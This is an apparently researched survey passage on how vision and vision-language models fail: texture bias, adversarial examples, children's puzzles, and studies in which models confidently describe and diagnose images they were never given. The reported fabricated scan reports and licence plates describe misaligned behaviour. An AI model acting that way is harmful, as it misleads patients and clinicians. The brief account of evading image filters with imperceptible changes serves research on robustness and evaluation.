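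Image recognition networks could still classify photographs after researchers destroyed the objects' overall shape, as long as the texture remained, but they did badly on sketches. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge got high ImageNet scores from networks that could examine only small patches of a picture.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. For example, they used software to give a photograph of a cat the texture of elephant skin. They showed 1,280 such pictures to people and to four networks, after checking that the networks could classify the original objects and textures correctly. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 categories, such as cat, elephant or clock. The researchers told them that there was no right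 or wrong answer.

When people chose one of the two categories in the picture, they chose the one that matched the shape 95.9% of the time. A widely used network called ResNet-50 did so only 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. It is hard to call the networks' answers mistakes, because nothing in their training had shown that shape should count more than texture. In ordinary photographs, cats have fur and elephants have elephant skin. Freeborn counts surface texture as a shortcut, although an elephant's skin is part of the elephant, unlike the scenery behind it.

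To find out whether the networks could learn to use shape, Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. After training on these pictures, ResNet-50 chose shape over texture 81% of the time. The preference for texture therefore came mostly from the training pictures, not from the design of the network. Texture had been enough to classify many ordinary ImageNet photographs. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right category among its top five guesses for 70% of them, but the same design managed only 10% when trained and tested on the repainted pictures.

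The ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures also coped better with most kinds of distortion, such as added noise and changes of contrast, although its training had included none of them. It did worse with blurred pictures. It was also less accurate on ordinary photographs, but a version trained on both kinds of picture and then again on ordinary ones scored 76.7% on ordinary photographs, slightly above the original network's 76.1%. Learning to use shape made much more difference when conditions changed than it did on the benchmark.

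Chandhok, Fan and colleagues found in *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) that some vision-language models also appear to rely more on texture than on shape. LLaVA-NeXT, an openly available model, named 67.5% of objects correctly in ordinary photographs. Its accuracy fell to 52.4% when the researchers reduced the photographs to outlines, but only to 65.2% when they cut the photographs into patches and shuffled the patches. However, outlines look less like ordinary photographs than shuffled patches do, so the model may have done worse on outlines partly because they were unfamiliar. Geirhos and colleagues made their images of cats with elephant skin to avoid this problem.

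### A classifier trained on the wrong labels

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. The change can be too small for a person to notice, yet a classifier that correctly labelled a photograph "dog" may label the altered version "cat". Early explanations mostly treated this as a defect caused by accidents in the training data or by the odd geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

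Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed instead that the classifier is responding to real patterns that people cannot see. They use "feature" in a broad sense, for any function f that turns a picture x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. Suppose there are two categories, and the label y is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that on average over all the pictures

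E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an opponent has made the worst permitted change δ to each picture:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training reinforces the use of any feature that predicts the label, including non-robust ones.

To test whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looked wrong to people:

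1. They trained an ordinary classifier on a standard collection of photographs.
2. They took each training photograph, such as one of a dog, and picked a target category, such as cat.
3. They altered the pixels very slightly, so that the classifier labelled the photograph "cat".
4. They changed the photograph's official label to "cat" as well. A person would still see a dog and think that someone had mislabelled it.
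5. They trained a new classifier on nothing but these altered photographs and their new labels.
6. They tested the new classifier on ordinary, unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

The researchers picked the target category at random in one version of the experiment and by a fixed rule in the other. Under the fixed rule, for example, the target for every dog was "cat". They ran both versions on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, and on a simplified version of ImageNet.

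| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with targets set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. The version with the fixed rule gives the stronger evidence, although its scores are lower. Every picture labelled "cat" in that training set looked like a dog. A classifier that learned only from what people can see would have called dogs cats and got nearly everything wrong on the real photographs. The new classifier instead recognised many real cats. The altered dogs had nothing useful in common with real cats except what the tiny changes had added, so those changes must have added patterns found in photographs of real cats.

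The evidence from random targets is slightly weaker. Gabriel Goh, a machine learning researcher, showed that a little information from visible features can leak into that training set and account for a small part of the accuracy. Under the fixed rule, any such information would instead push the classifier towards the wrong answer.

These patterns also leave a classifier open to attack, because a change too small to see can replace the patterns of one category with those of another. Ilyas and colleagues analyse this in a simple mathematical model in which each category is a bell-shaped cloud of points. For example, suppose a classifier has two independent measurements of each picture. The first averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages only +0.1 for dogs and −0.1 for cats, but its standard deviation is just 0.05, which makes it the more reliable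 guide. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average for dogs divided by its variance, which gives

score = 1 × (first measurement) + 40 × (second measurement),

and it answers "dog" when the score is positive. A typical dog scores 1 + 4 = 5. To turn that into "cat", an attacker would have to lower the first measurement by more than 5, but could get the same result by lowering the second by just over 0.125. A classifier that gave the second measurement less weight would be harder to fool, but it would also make more mistakes on pictures that nobody had altered.

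In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took a classifier trained to resist attacks and made a set of pictures that kept mainly the features it relied on. A new classifier trained on these pictures in the ordinary way resisted attacks fairly well, so the weakness depends on the training pictures as well as the training method. An attack designed for one classifier often works on another, partly because both have probably learned the same invisible patterns. Among five network designs, those that learned most from the mislabelled pictures were also fooled most often by attacks designed for other classifiers.

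Some adversarial examples work differently. The machine learning researcher Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a new classifier could learn nothing useful, and Ilyas and colleagues accepted that attacks might have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one particular set of weights. A successful attack alone therefore doesn't show whether the model was using a real pattern or had a defect.

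The experiment also does not show what the invisible patterns are. The test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs, so the patterns might be features of cats, or might come from how people took, chose and compressed those pictures. In the second case they would be shortcuts, and a classifier that used them might fail on photographs from another source.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon". Developers trained the classifier only for accuracy, which does not favour whiskers over any other pattern that predicts "cat" equally well. They add that as long as a classifier relies on patterns people cannot see, no explanation of its answers can be both meaningful to people and faithful to what it does. It is therefore difficult to check how the classifier reaches its answers before trusting it, even if those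 answers are usually right.

### Children's puzzles and burning ice

Vision-language models can do much more than label images. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, scored 92.8% on a benchmark of college-level questions with pictures. In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave a preview version of the model 388 puzzles based on textbooks and tests for children under 12.

In one puzzle, tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the task is to say which item goes into which bin. Others involve finding the piece that fits a gap, counting the blocks in a stack when some are hidden, or choosing the correct side view of a structure. Two experts checked that each puzzle had a single clear answer and that solving it depended mostly on looking.

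Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 49.7% right, the best score of any model in the study. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 34.4%, and most of the others got less than 25%. Sixteen adults, all with university degrees, averaged 94.1%. The adults made no mistakes counting blocks, while Gemini was right 20.5% of the time.

The comparison with children is based on less evidence. Twenty children at each of ages 3, 6, 10 and 12, all from a single school, tried only 20 of the puzzles. On these, Gemini did better than the average three-year-old but scored about 20 percentage points lower than the six-year-olds. Most of the other models did worse than the three-year-olds.

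In the puzzle with the bins, Gemini described each line's route in words, switched to the wrong line at a crossing, and so swapped two of the bins. Chen, Xie and colleagues think this is typical. They suggest that models convert a picture into something like a description before reasoning about it, and lose whatever is hard to put into words, such as the exact curve of a line. A training experiment fits this explanation. After practice on 1,400 similar puzzles, a smaller model's overall score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score on following lines and paths fell from 10.8% to 9.6%.

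None of the three image generators in the study drew a correct path through any maze. This result fits less well with the idea that words are the main obstacle, because models that answer by drawing on the picture should then do better on mazes. The image generators may have had other weaknesses, though.

In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) used pictures that contradict common expectations. Their benchmark, ContraSense, includes a small wooden boat in a modern bathroom, a black banana, a cat towering over city buildings and an ice cube burning on a metal tray. A language model wrote the captions and questions, and an image generator drew the scenes. Five people then checked the results and removed questions that gave away their own answers, such as one that asked for the colour of "the green tiger". Each picture comes with six multiple-choice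 questions, covering what the objects are, their colour and number, how they relate, whether anything is odd, and which description fits best.

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, scored 60.03%, and people scored 96.04%. The scoring is harsh, because each picture gets the score of the worst of its six answers. A model whose errors were independent of one another would score 60% even if it got about 92% of the individual questions right. However, GPT-4.1 scored 86.08% under the same rule on ordinary pictures with nearly the same kinds of question, so harsh scoring does not explain the drop. Lin and colleagues also picked out questions for which the expected answer was wrong, and on those it scored only 45.01%, with five options to choose from. GPT-4.1 had written the captions and questions, which may have helped it.

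Classic visual illusions can reveal the same reliance on expectation. In a typical one, two lines of equal length look unequal. A model trained on descriptions of the illusion can answer "equal" without comparing the lines, whereas a person who looks at them may well get it wrong. Lengthening one of the lines changes the correct answer, but *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports that many models keep their original answer after changes of this kind. High scores on the unaltered illusions are therefore poor evidence that a model has examined the images.

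The BabyVision and ContraSense experiments used only models from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to how newer models would do.

### Failing to see and failing to use what was seen

A wrong answer from a vision-language model doesn't show where the error arose. Many of these models have an image encoder, which turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model, which produces the answer. A small connecting part converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. If the model fails to identify a dog as a beagle, the encoder may not have recorded the breed, or the language model may have failed to use that information.

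To distinguish these cases, Chandhok and colleagues used probes. A probe is a very simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity while leaving the model itself unchanged. If a probe can name the breed from the encoder's output alone, then the encoder has recorded information about the breed. As a check, they also trained probes on shuffled labels. Those probes should fail if the information really comes from the encoder and not from the probe's own training. For LLaVA-NeXT, they compared what a probe could read from the encoder with what the model answered:

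| Task | Probe on the image encoder | Model's written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Naming everyday objects | 97.3% | 94.1% |
| Naming dog breeds | 90.4% | 31.0% |
| Counting one to four objects | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| Saying whether one object is left of, right of, above or below another | 49.8% | 37.6% |

The model did badly on dog breeds even though its encoder's output contained most of the information it needed. A probe on the connecting part still reached 87.2% accuracy, so most of the information was lost in the language model. Chandhok and colleagues suspect that the language model contains information about breeds but never learned to match it to the encoder's output. Only 0.17% of the examples in one dataset used to tune LLaVA models concerned dog breeds. A version with a much larger language model still named only 49.4% of breeds correctly.

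On questions about spatial arrangement, where guessing would give 25%, they blame the encoder because the probe found the right relation only about half the time. Another of their results casts doubt on this explanation. The larger version of LLaVA-1.5, an earlier model, answered 74.0% of these questions correctly, although a probe on its encoder reached only 50.5%. The language model receives the picture only through the encoder, and a language model without any picture scored 25.6%, so the encoder must have passed on more than the probe found. The probe used an average over all parts of the picture, which may have blurred the information about where things were. Although a successful probe is good evidence that information is present, a failed probe may have missed information in a form it could not read.

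Changing the picture can sometimes fix a recognition failure. *SemVink* (2025) describes pictures with hidden content that people can find by stepping back. Models missed it at full size but found it when the researchers shrank the picture. At full size, background detail filled the model's input with hundreds of repetitive image tokens. The models were unchanged, so they could already recognise the hidden content but needed a smaller picture to do so.

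Researchers can also ask follow-up questions, as Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues did in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026). They showed a model a photograph of Mukden Palace in Shenyang, China, and asked which country it was in. The model answered "Beijing", which is a city rather than a country, and the wrong city. When they asked whether the building was Mukden Palace, it answered no and named the Forbidden City, so it had not recognised the building. In a second example, the model wrongly gave an insect's native region as the East Coast of North America. It correctly answered yes when asked whether the insect was a pale tussock moth, a species native to Europe and Asia, so this error came after recognition.

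Vo and colleagues counted something as recognised only if the model accepted its true name and rejected three false ones, to guard against models that simply say yes. If the model recognised it but answered the original question wrongly, they asked again with the name included. A correct answer then meant that the model had the fact but had not retrieved it from the picture. Earlier studies of the internal workings of such models suggest that this happens because recognition comes too late in the processing for the model to look up the fact. Asking the model to name the thing before answering improves its performance.

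### Whether the puzzles matter in use

One reply to these results is that deployed systems rarely face such puzzles. Software that reads invoices, for example, will never be given a picture of a cat the size of an office block. The ContraSense experiments give this reply some support, since the eight models scored between 79% and 92% on ordinary pictures, though partly because models can often answer questions about such pictures without using the image. Capability is always relative to a range of conditions, so a buyer can choose a range that excludes the strange pictures.

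Some of the evidence comes from ordinary pictures. LLaVA-NeXT, for example, failed to name the breeds of dogs in photographs. Other tests look artificial but require something that people do at work. One task in *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (Berman and Deng, 2025) was designed to resemble reading a wiring diagram, and the model has to follow a wire from a port on a circuit board to the right component. Berman and Deng report that models struggled most with this kind of tracing and tried to use other cues in the picture instead. In another of their tests, which asked whether two pictures showed the same object after it had moved or turned, a person got every answer right, but leading models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, did no better than chance.

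Rare cases may also be important even when they barely affect an average score. If one picture in a hundred were as odd as those in ContraSense, GPT-4.1's average on the same measure would fall only from 86.1% to 85.8%, a drop hardly anyone would notice. Such errors are acceptable in sorting holiday photographs but much less so in reading X-rays, where the purpose is often to find the patient who does not fit the usual pattern. Lin and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that relies on what traffic lights usually look like and misjudges one in odd lighting or behind an obstruction.

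The reply fails when someone chooses pictures to fool the system. A person who wants to get a forbidden image past an automatic filter can keep altering it until it gets through, even if images that fool the filter rarely turn up by accident. A high score on ordinary photographs offers no protection against this, and the person may exploit the same invisible patterns that helped produce the score.

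## Answering questions about pictures that were never supplied

The simplest way to find out whether a model needs a picture is to leave the picture out. In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford University did this with some of the leading models of the time. They found that the models usually described the missing pictures anyway and answered many of the questions correctly.

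### Descriptions of missing pictures

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories, such as what number was on a licence plate or what tissue a microscope slide showed. They sent the questions as text only, with no warning that a picture was missing. A response counted as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing picture nor expressed any doubt. Researchers usually use "hallucination" for a different error, in which a model adds false details to something that is there.

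The models, which included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described pictures they had not been given more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro reported that a Texas licence plate read "BYR 3342" and that a crowd contained 98 people. GPT-5 said the tissue on a slide was kidney, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was heart muscle and described its branching fibres.

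The rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models when the researchers added a common instruction to base all statements on the visual evidence. The companies' chat apps detected the missing picture more often than the interfaces that programmers use, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" to the question raised the rate in the apps to similar levels. That false line gives the model some reason to expect a picture, but a person who read it would look for the attachment and report that there wasn't one.

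The exact percentages are less reliable than the examples. GPT-5 judged the responses, and the researchers asked it only whether each one mentioned a missing picture or showed uncertainty. A one-word answer that described nothing would therefore count as a mirage. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave the same instructions to a smaller judge model and compared its verdicts with human labels on 420 responses. The human labels confirmed fewer than half of the mirages it reported. Some of those responses were about a wrong picture rather than a missing one, which made judging harder, so the error in the Stanford figures may be smaller.

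### Invented diagnoses and failed uploads

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a mole, a heart tracing, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide, none of which they supplied. They ran each request 200 times. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. Frequent diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment.

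This experiment used a single model, and the request falsely stated that there was one attachment. It also asked for a final diagnosis, which people mostly want when they suspect that something is wrong. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the answers also tilt towards disease because pictures tend to get into training data when they show something noteworthy. A mole in a published photograph is more likely to be a melanoma than the average mole is.

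A falsely normal result could be just as harmful as a false diagnosis. When the Stanford researchers asked GPT-5 whether a missing chest X-ray showed anything abnormal, it produced a report in the usual medical format that found no acute abnormality. A patient whose X-ray failed to upload could get the all-clear this way.

If a clinic sends a model 1,000 scans and ten of the files are corrupt, the clinic may get back 1,000 plausible reports, with nothing to show which ten came from the corrupt files. Mohammad Asadi, the study's first author, described a similar risk in Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*. A doctor or a second program that sees only the text of the reports cannot catch the error.

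Ordinary software can easily remove some of this danger without improving the model. It can check that a file has arrived and opens properly. It can also put each question to the model with and without the picture, and reject answers that stay the same. Asadi and colleagues report that a heart-diagnosis system with such checks produced no mirages, although its component models still produced them when used alone.

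### Six benchmarks with and without their pictures

Asadi and colleagues next gave four models the questions from six established benchmarks, three of them medical, first with the pictures or videos and then without them. They instructed the models to answer, and to select exactly one option on the multiple-choice tests, so answering was not in itself a failure. They divided each model's accuracy without pictures by its accuracy with them and called the result the mirage score. The models' average scores were between 70% and 80%. Scores on the benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

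Mirage scores include lucky guesses, so they exaggerate how much the wording of a question reveals about its answer. On MicroVQA, a benchmark of 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 456 questions (43.8%) correctly without the images and 61.5% with them. Its mirage score was 43.8 / 61.5, or about 71%.

The next step is not in the paper. With five options, guessing gives 20%, and subtracting that from both scores gives

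(43.8 − 20) / (61.5 − 20) = 23.8 / 41.5 ≈ 57%.

So GPT-5.1 could get a little over half of its above-chance score without looking at anything. *MicroVQA++* (2025) lists the benchmark's random score as about 22%, which would lower the result to 55%. The same calculation for the other two models with published counts gives a surprising result:

| Model | MicroVQA without images | MicroVQA with images | Mirage score | After subtracting chance (20%) |
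|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of the three models with images and lowest without them. About three quarters of its above-chance score depended on the images. Asadi and colleagues write that every model scored more without images on every benchmark than it gained from having them. These counts contradict that claim for Gemini 3 Pro on two benchmarks. On MicroVQA, it gained 36.7 points from the images, more than it scored without them. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark, it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points from them. The counts appear in a later part of the paper and may come from separate runs.

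Chance matters even more for VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark whose questions here were all yes-or-no. A model that scored 75% with the images would have a mirage score of 67% even if it guessed at random without them. This may partly explain why the medical benchmarks look so vulnerable.

The assumption that a model guesses each option equally often can also be wrong. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal tests, reports that a small model got 29.2% of the answers right with the questions hidden. The model chose option A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29% of the items.

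### Telling the model to guess

To find questions that don't need a picture, test designers often tell a model that the picture is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with leaving the picture out without saying so. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks they tried when they told it to guess. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 university subjects, it did better without the warning in 23 subjects and worse in five. Designers who ask models to guess will therefore miss some of the questions that a model can answer without pictures.

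The reason for the drop is less clear. Asadi and colleagues think the model works differently when it behaves as though there were a picture, and that it may then use hidden patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when told to guess. Familiarity with the tests does seem to help, because naming the benchmark in the instructions raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without pictures. But the instruction to guess also asked for a written reason, so the two conditions differed in more than one way. The researchers did not look inside the model, and they describe their explanation as inference.

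### A text-only model and a chest X-ray test

ReXVQA (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with about 696,000 questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. Pal and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the questions and answer options from radiologists' written reports, without the X-rays. They compared models with three radiology residents (doctors still training in the specialty) on 200 cases. MedGemma, Google's medical model, scored 83.84%, and the best resident scored 77.27%. The paper called this the first time AI had consistently exceeded experts at interpreting chest X-rays.

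Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model, which has three billion parameters and cannot take images as input, on 100,000 ReXVQA questions and answers with the X-rays removed. On held-out test questions, it outscored all the frontier vision-language models in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations. The model was released about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training is unlikely to have included the test questions.

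The small model had learned how the questions and their answer options tend to go together, though the researchers do not identify the individual cues. The comparison was uneven because the model had practised on 100,000 similar questions and the residents had not. The model cannot read X-rays at all, so beating the residents does not make it better at radiology than they are. Since a model can beat them without seeing an X-ray, MedGemma's higher score is not good evidence that it reads X-rays better than they do.

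Supporters of the performance-only view can accept all of this. The small model answers ReXVQA questions well, and the mistake was to treat that as the same task as reading X-rays. But to avoid this mistake, they have to find out how a system gets its answers, or at least test it on questions whose wording doesn't help it.

### Removing the questions that models can answer without pictures

Asadi and colleagues propose a cleaning method, B-Clean, that makes existing benchmarks harder to pass without looking:

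1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without pictures.
2. Remove each question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
3. If desired, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any public training questions, and remove whatever it can answer too.
4. Test the original models on the remaining questions, this time with pictures.

They applied the method to three benchmarks and three models, leaving out the optional third step. About three quarters of the questions disappeared. Each cell on the right of this table gives a model's accuracy with pictures before and after cleaning:

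| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

The rule is very strict, because a lucky guess by one model is enough to remove a question. Some arithmetic that the paper does not contain shows how much this matters. If three models guessed independently on MicroVQA, with a 20% chance each time, the share of questions that at least one of them got right would be

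1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%.

Even if no question gave away its answer and the models only guessed, B-Clean would remove nearly half of MicroVQA. It actually removed 77%, so the models were doing more than guessing. But given the three models' actual scores without images, B-Clean would have removed about 79% if their correct answers had been independent of each other. If the same questions had given away their answers to all three models, the correct answers would have overlapped and B-Clean would have removed fewer questions. What B-Clean removes from MicroVQA therefore depends heavily on which models are used and how many.

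GPT-5.1's score of 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA also needs explaining, because guessing would average 20%. The cleaned set was built to contain only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image. If a question's wording leads the model to a wrong answer, and the image doesn't change that answer, the model will get the question wrong again. A model that ignored the images and always repeated its answers would score zero. The low score therefore suggests that many of the remaining questions have misleading wording. The evidence is not strong, because GPT-5.1 got 37 questions right where guessing would average 48, and guessing would get 37 or fewer right about one time in twenty.

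Asadi and colleagues stress that the order of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro came first on all three before and after the cleaning, and only the other two models changed places. Those two were 0.4 points apart on the original MedXpertQA-MM and about five questions apart on the cleaned MMMU-Pro. Differences this small are poor evidence that the original rankings were wrong.

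The researchers say the cleaned scores are good only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning, and that some questions models can answer without pictures may remain. They do not claim that models never use images or that every high score is invalid. Their MMMU-Pro results show that the models do use images, since all three got between 67% and 73% of the cleaned questions right with the pictures, although none had answered any of these questions correctly without them.

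A less strict rule would keep more of each benchmark. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) removed a question only when a group of models averaged at least two thirds on it without the image. This rule and a second one, which removed questions that every model answered correctly, together cut 30% of the questions across 43 benchmarks. The share cut ranged from zero on 14 benchmarks to 78.3% on one science test.

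Neither rule protects a benchmark for long. The designers of one legal test set filtered it until a particular model could no longer find the answers from the options alone. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* reports that GPT-5.6, a later and stronger model, found 51.5% of the answers this way.

### Removing part of the picture

Leaving out the whole picture shows whether a model can do without it, but not which parts the model uses when it has one. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) therefore removed pictures bit by bit in *Seeing without Looking*. Their main benchmark, POPE, asks whether a named object is in a photograph. When they randomly deleted three quarters of the image tokens, the accuracy of two models fell by only about 3%. The remaining tokens may have contained information about the deleted parts, because the image encoder had already mixed information from across the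 picture. But blacking out much of the photograph itself, or covering it with noise, also did surprisingly little harm.

However, all seven models in the study fell to nearly chance accuracy when given no image. The questions differed from those in the Stanford study, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. "Is there a baseball glove in the image?" contains few clues to the answer, whereas a medical question may include the patient's history and five carefully worded options.

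Lan and colleagues then removed only the object being asked about. When they blacked out its exact shape, the models still answered yes between 67% and 94% of the time. Some of those answers are reasonable, because a black patch in the shape of a glove suggests a glove. When they covered the whole area with a black rectangle, the rate fell to between 44% and 84%. They also used image-editing software to replace the object with something unrelated, so that the right answer was always no, and the models still answered yes in 27% to 63% of cases. The models appear to rely partly on the rest of the scene, as a person might expect a glove at a baseball game, but a person who could see an unrelated object in the player's hand would probably stop expecting a glove.

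Offering the models "unknown" as an answer helped only sometimes. Without an image, six of the seven never chose it. Yet one of those six, a large Qwen model, chose it 81% of the time when the image was covered in heavy noise, so it could evidently give that answer when it lacked evidence.

In clinics, poor-quality images are a more common problem than missing ones. In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) blurred medical images or added noise to them in small steps until they were black. They used only cases that a model had answered correctly and confidently before the images were damaged, and MedGemma was the only one of three models with enough of these. When its share of confident correct answers had fallen to what it could get by always giving the most common answer, MedGemma still gave a definite answer, instead of choosing "I don't know", in 16% to 100% of cases,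 depending on the type of image and damage. Hao and Floresca caution that some of those answers may still have been based on real evidence in the image.

### What the results imply about current models

In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the Stanford study as further evidence that these systems are far from general intelligence. He concluded that jobs that require visual understanding, such as architecture and film editing, are probably safe until someone develops entirely new techniques. He also argued that nobody should trust a household robot that cannot understand what is in front of it.

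These conclusions go well beyond the study. A robot's camera normally supplies a picture, so the low scores on visual puzzles support Marcus's point about robots better than the models' answers about missing pictures do. Asadi himself told Live Science that AI models "are very good at interpreting images", though he said they are also very good at convincing people of things.

An unsigned blog post, *AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed* (2026), blames the benchmarks instead and points out that the problem is old. By 2017, a model that ignored the pictures could answer 67% of the yes-or-no questions on a popular test correctly. A year later, John Zech and colleagues found that a pneumonia detector had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. This helped it predict pneumonia, because 34.2% of the X-rays from one hospital showed the disease, compared with 1.2% in another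 collection.

The blog post is right that a test cannot measure sight if its questions can be answered without the pictures. That flaw explains why the models' answers were correct, but not why a model described a licence plate that nobody had shown it, which is a fault in the model regardless of the benchmark.

The post also predicts that the problem will get worse as language models learn more. Its main evidence is that GPT-4.1 described missing pictures 43% of the time and GPT-5.1 93.5%. However, those figures count confident descriptions, not correct answers. Without pictures, Gemini 3 Pro got fewer questions right than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on all three benchmarks that the Stanford team cleaned. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, larger versions of one open model also answered without proper evidence less often than smaller ones.

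### Two proposed mechanisms

A model that gives the right answer without a picture might be working from the words alone, or it might be producing internal activity similar to what a real picture would cause. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mirage Probes* that both happen, and call the first mechanism textual bias and the second a spurious image. Rewriting a benchmark's questions could remove textual biases but would not affect spurious images.

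Ben-Levi and colleagues investigated whether models also behave this way when they have a picture. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer, in similar words, with and without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model had objected when the image was missing. They then reworded each question four times and looked for cases in which one wording produced a mirage-like answer and another a non-mirage-like one. Finally, they trained probes to distinguish the two kinds of answer using the model's internal activity while it had the image.

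For the smaller of two open models, simple probes of the main internal activity were right 75% of the time on VQA-RAD, 65% on MMMU-Pro and 68% on MedXpertQA, where guessing would give 50%. Probes that compared the model's activity with and without the image reached 97.4% on VQA-RAD. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers also compared the two conditions to create the labels.

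To measure how much the wording helps, Ben-Levi and colleagues defined a Prior Harnessing Index:

PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?"),

with no image in either case. A positive value means that reading the question makes the correct answer more probable. For the smaller model the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the question typically made the correct answer about 3.3 times as probable. On VQA-RAD it was −0.41, which means that the question made the correct answer less probable. Ben-Levi and colleagues infer that mirages on VQA-RAD come mainly from spurious images, since the words give so little help, while the other benchmarks produce a mixture.

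This inference is weak. On VQA-RAD, a person would need the image to answer 98% of the questions that received mirage-like answers, but also 99% of the others. The probes also did not improve when the researchers trained them only on questions that seemed to need the image, although one might expect them to if these questions involved a separate mechanism. Hao and Floresca also object to the labels, because a model may read an image properly and still give the answer it would have guessed without it, especially when the only options are yes and no. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two mechanisms as a hypothesis, and say that testing it would require changing the models' internal activity and observing the effect.

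### Training models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues trace the problem to the way developers train these models. Let Q be the question, V the picture and A the answer. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Compare the best possible model that ignores pictures with the best possible model that uses them. The difference between their average losses is

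I(A; V | Q),

the amount of information that the picture adds about the answer once the question is known. Suppose, for example, that the wording of a yes-or-no question makes "yes" 90% likely and the picture settles the matter. Ignoring the picture then costs about 0.47 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if the wording gave no hint. The more the wording gives away, the less training discourages a model from ignoring the picture. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched pictures, so nothing teaches the model to decline.

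Their experiments support this account. When the picture was blank or wrong, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered as if it had proper evidence in 44.7% of cases. Further training on ordinary questions with the correct pictures raised its accuracy on such questions from 49.0% to 56.2%, but it also raised the rate of unsupported answers to 96.4%, making the model much less safe to use when a picture is missing.

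Ahmed and colleagues then trained ten open models on questions paired with either the correct picture, a blank, an unrelated picture or a wrong picture of the same kind, teaching them to decline to answer unless the picture was correct. Before this training, the models gave unsupported answers to 45% to 88% of the questions without a correct picture, and afterwards to 3% to 18%. They also became more likely to decline when the picture was correct. Across four training runs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined in 3.5% to 25% of these cases.

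These were fairly small models, and developers have yet to show that the method works on the largest ones. Ahmed and colleagues also gave questions from ten subject areas to five models through online programming interfaces. For 46% of the questions, at least one of the five was right without the picture. Adding the pictures raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points, depending on the subject.

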